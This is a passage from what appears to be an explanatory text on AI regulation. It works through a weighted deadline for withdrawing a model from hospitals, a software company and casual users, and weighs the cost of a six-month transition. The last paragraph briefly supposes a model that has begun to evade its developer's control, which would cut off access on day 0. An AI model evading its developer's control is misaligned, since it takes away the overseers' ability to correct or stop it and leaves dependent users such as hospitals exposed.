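0.70 × 14 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.05 × 180 ≈ 34 days

Giving everyone the hospitals' deadline would let all users continue for 180 days. A single deadline of 34 days would allow the same total use as separate deadlines, but it would rush the hospitals and give casual users more time than they need.

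The regulator can also check whether giving hospitals six months to switch is worth the risk. In the earlier recall example, the model caused $40 million more harm a month than its substitutes. If harm were proportional to use, the hospitals' share would be $2 million a month, or $12 million over the six months. The longer schedule would be justified if it saved hospitals and patients more than $12 million compared with an abrupt switch. The hospitals' actual share is probably lower, because their staff are known and their tools are restricted.

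If an attack were under way, or the model had begun to evade its developer's control, all three customers would lose access on day 0. The casual user would be annoyed and the software company would miss some deadlines. The hospital could carry on safely only if it had already tested its fallback, so the regulator should require that test before letting a hospital use an exempt model for patient care.
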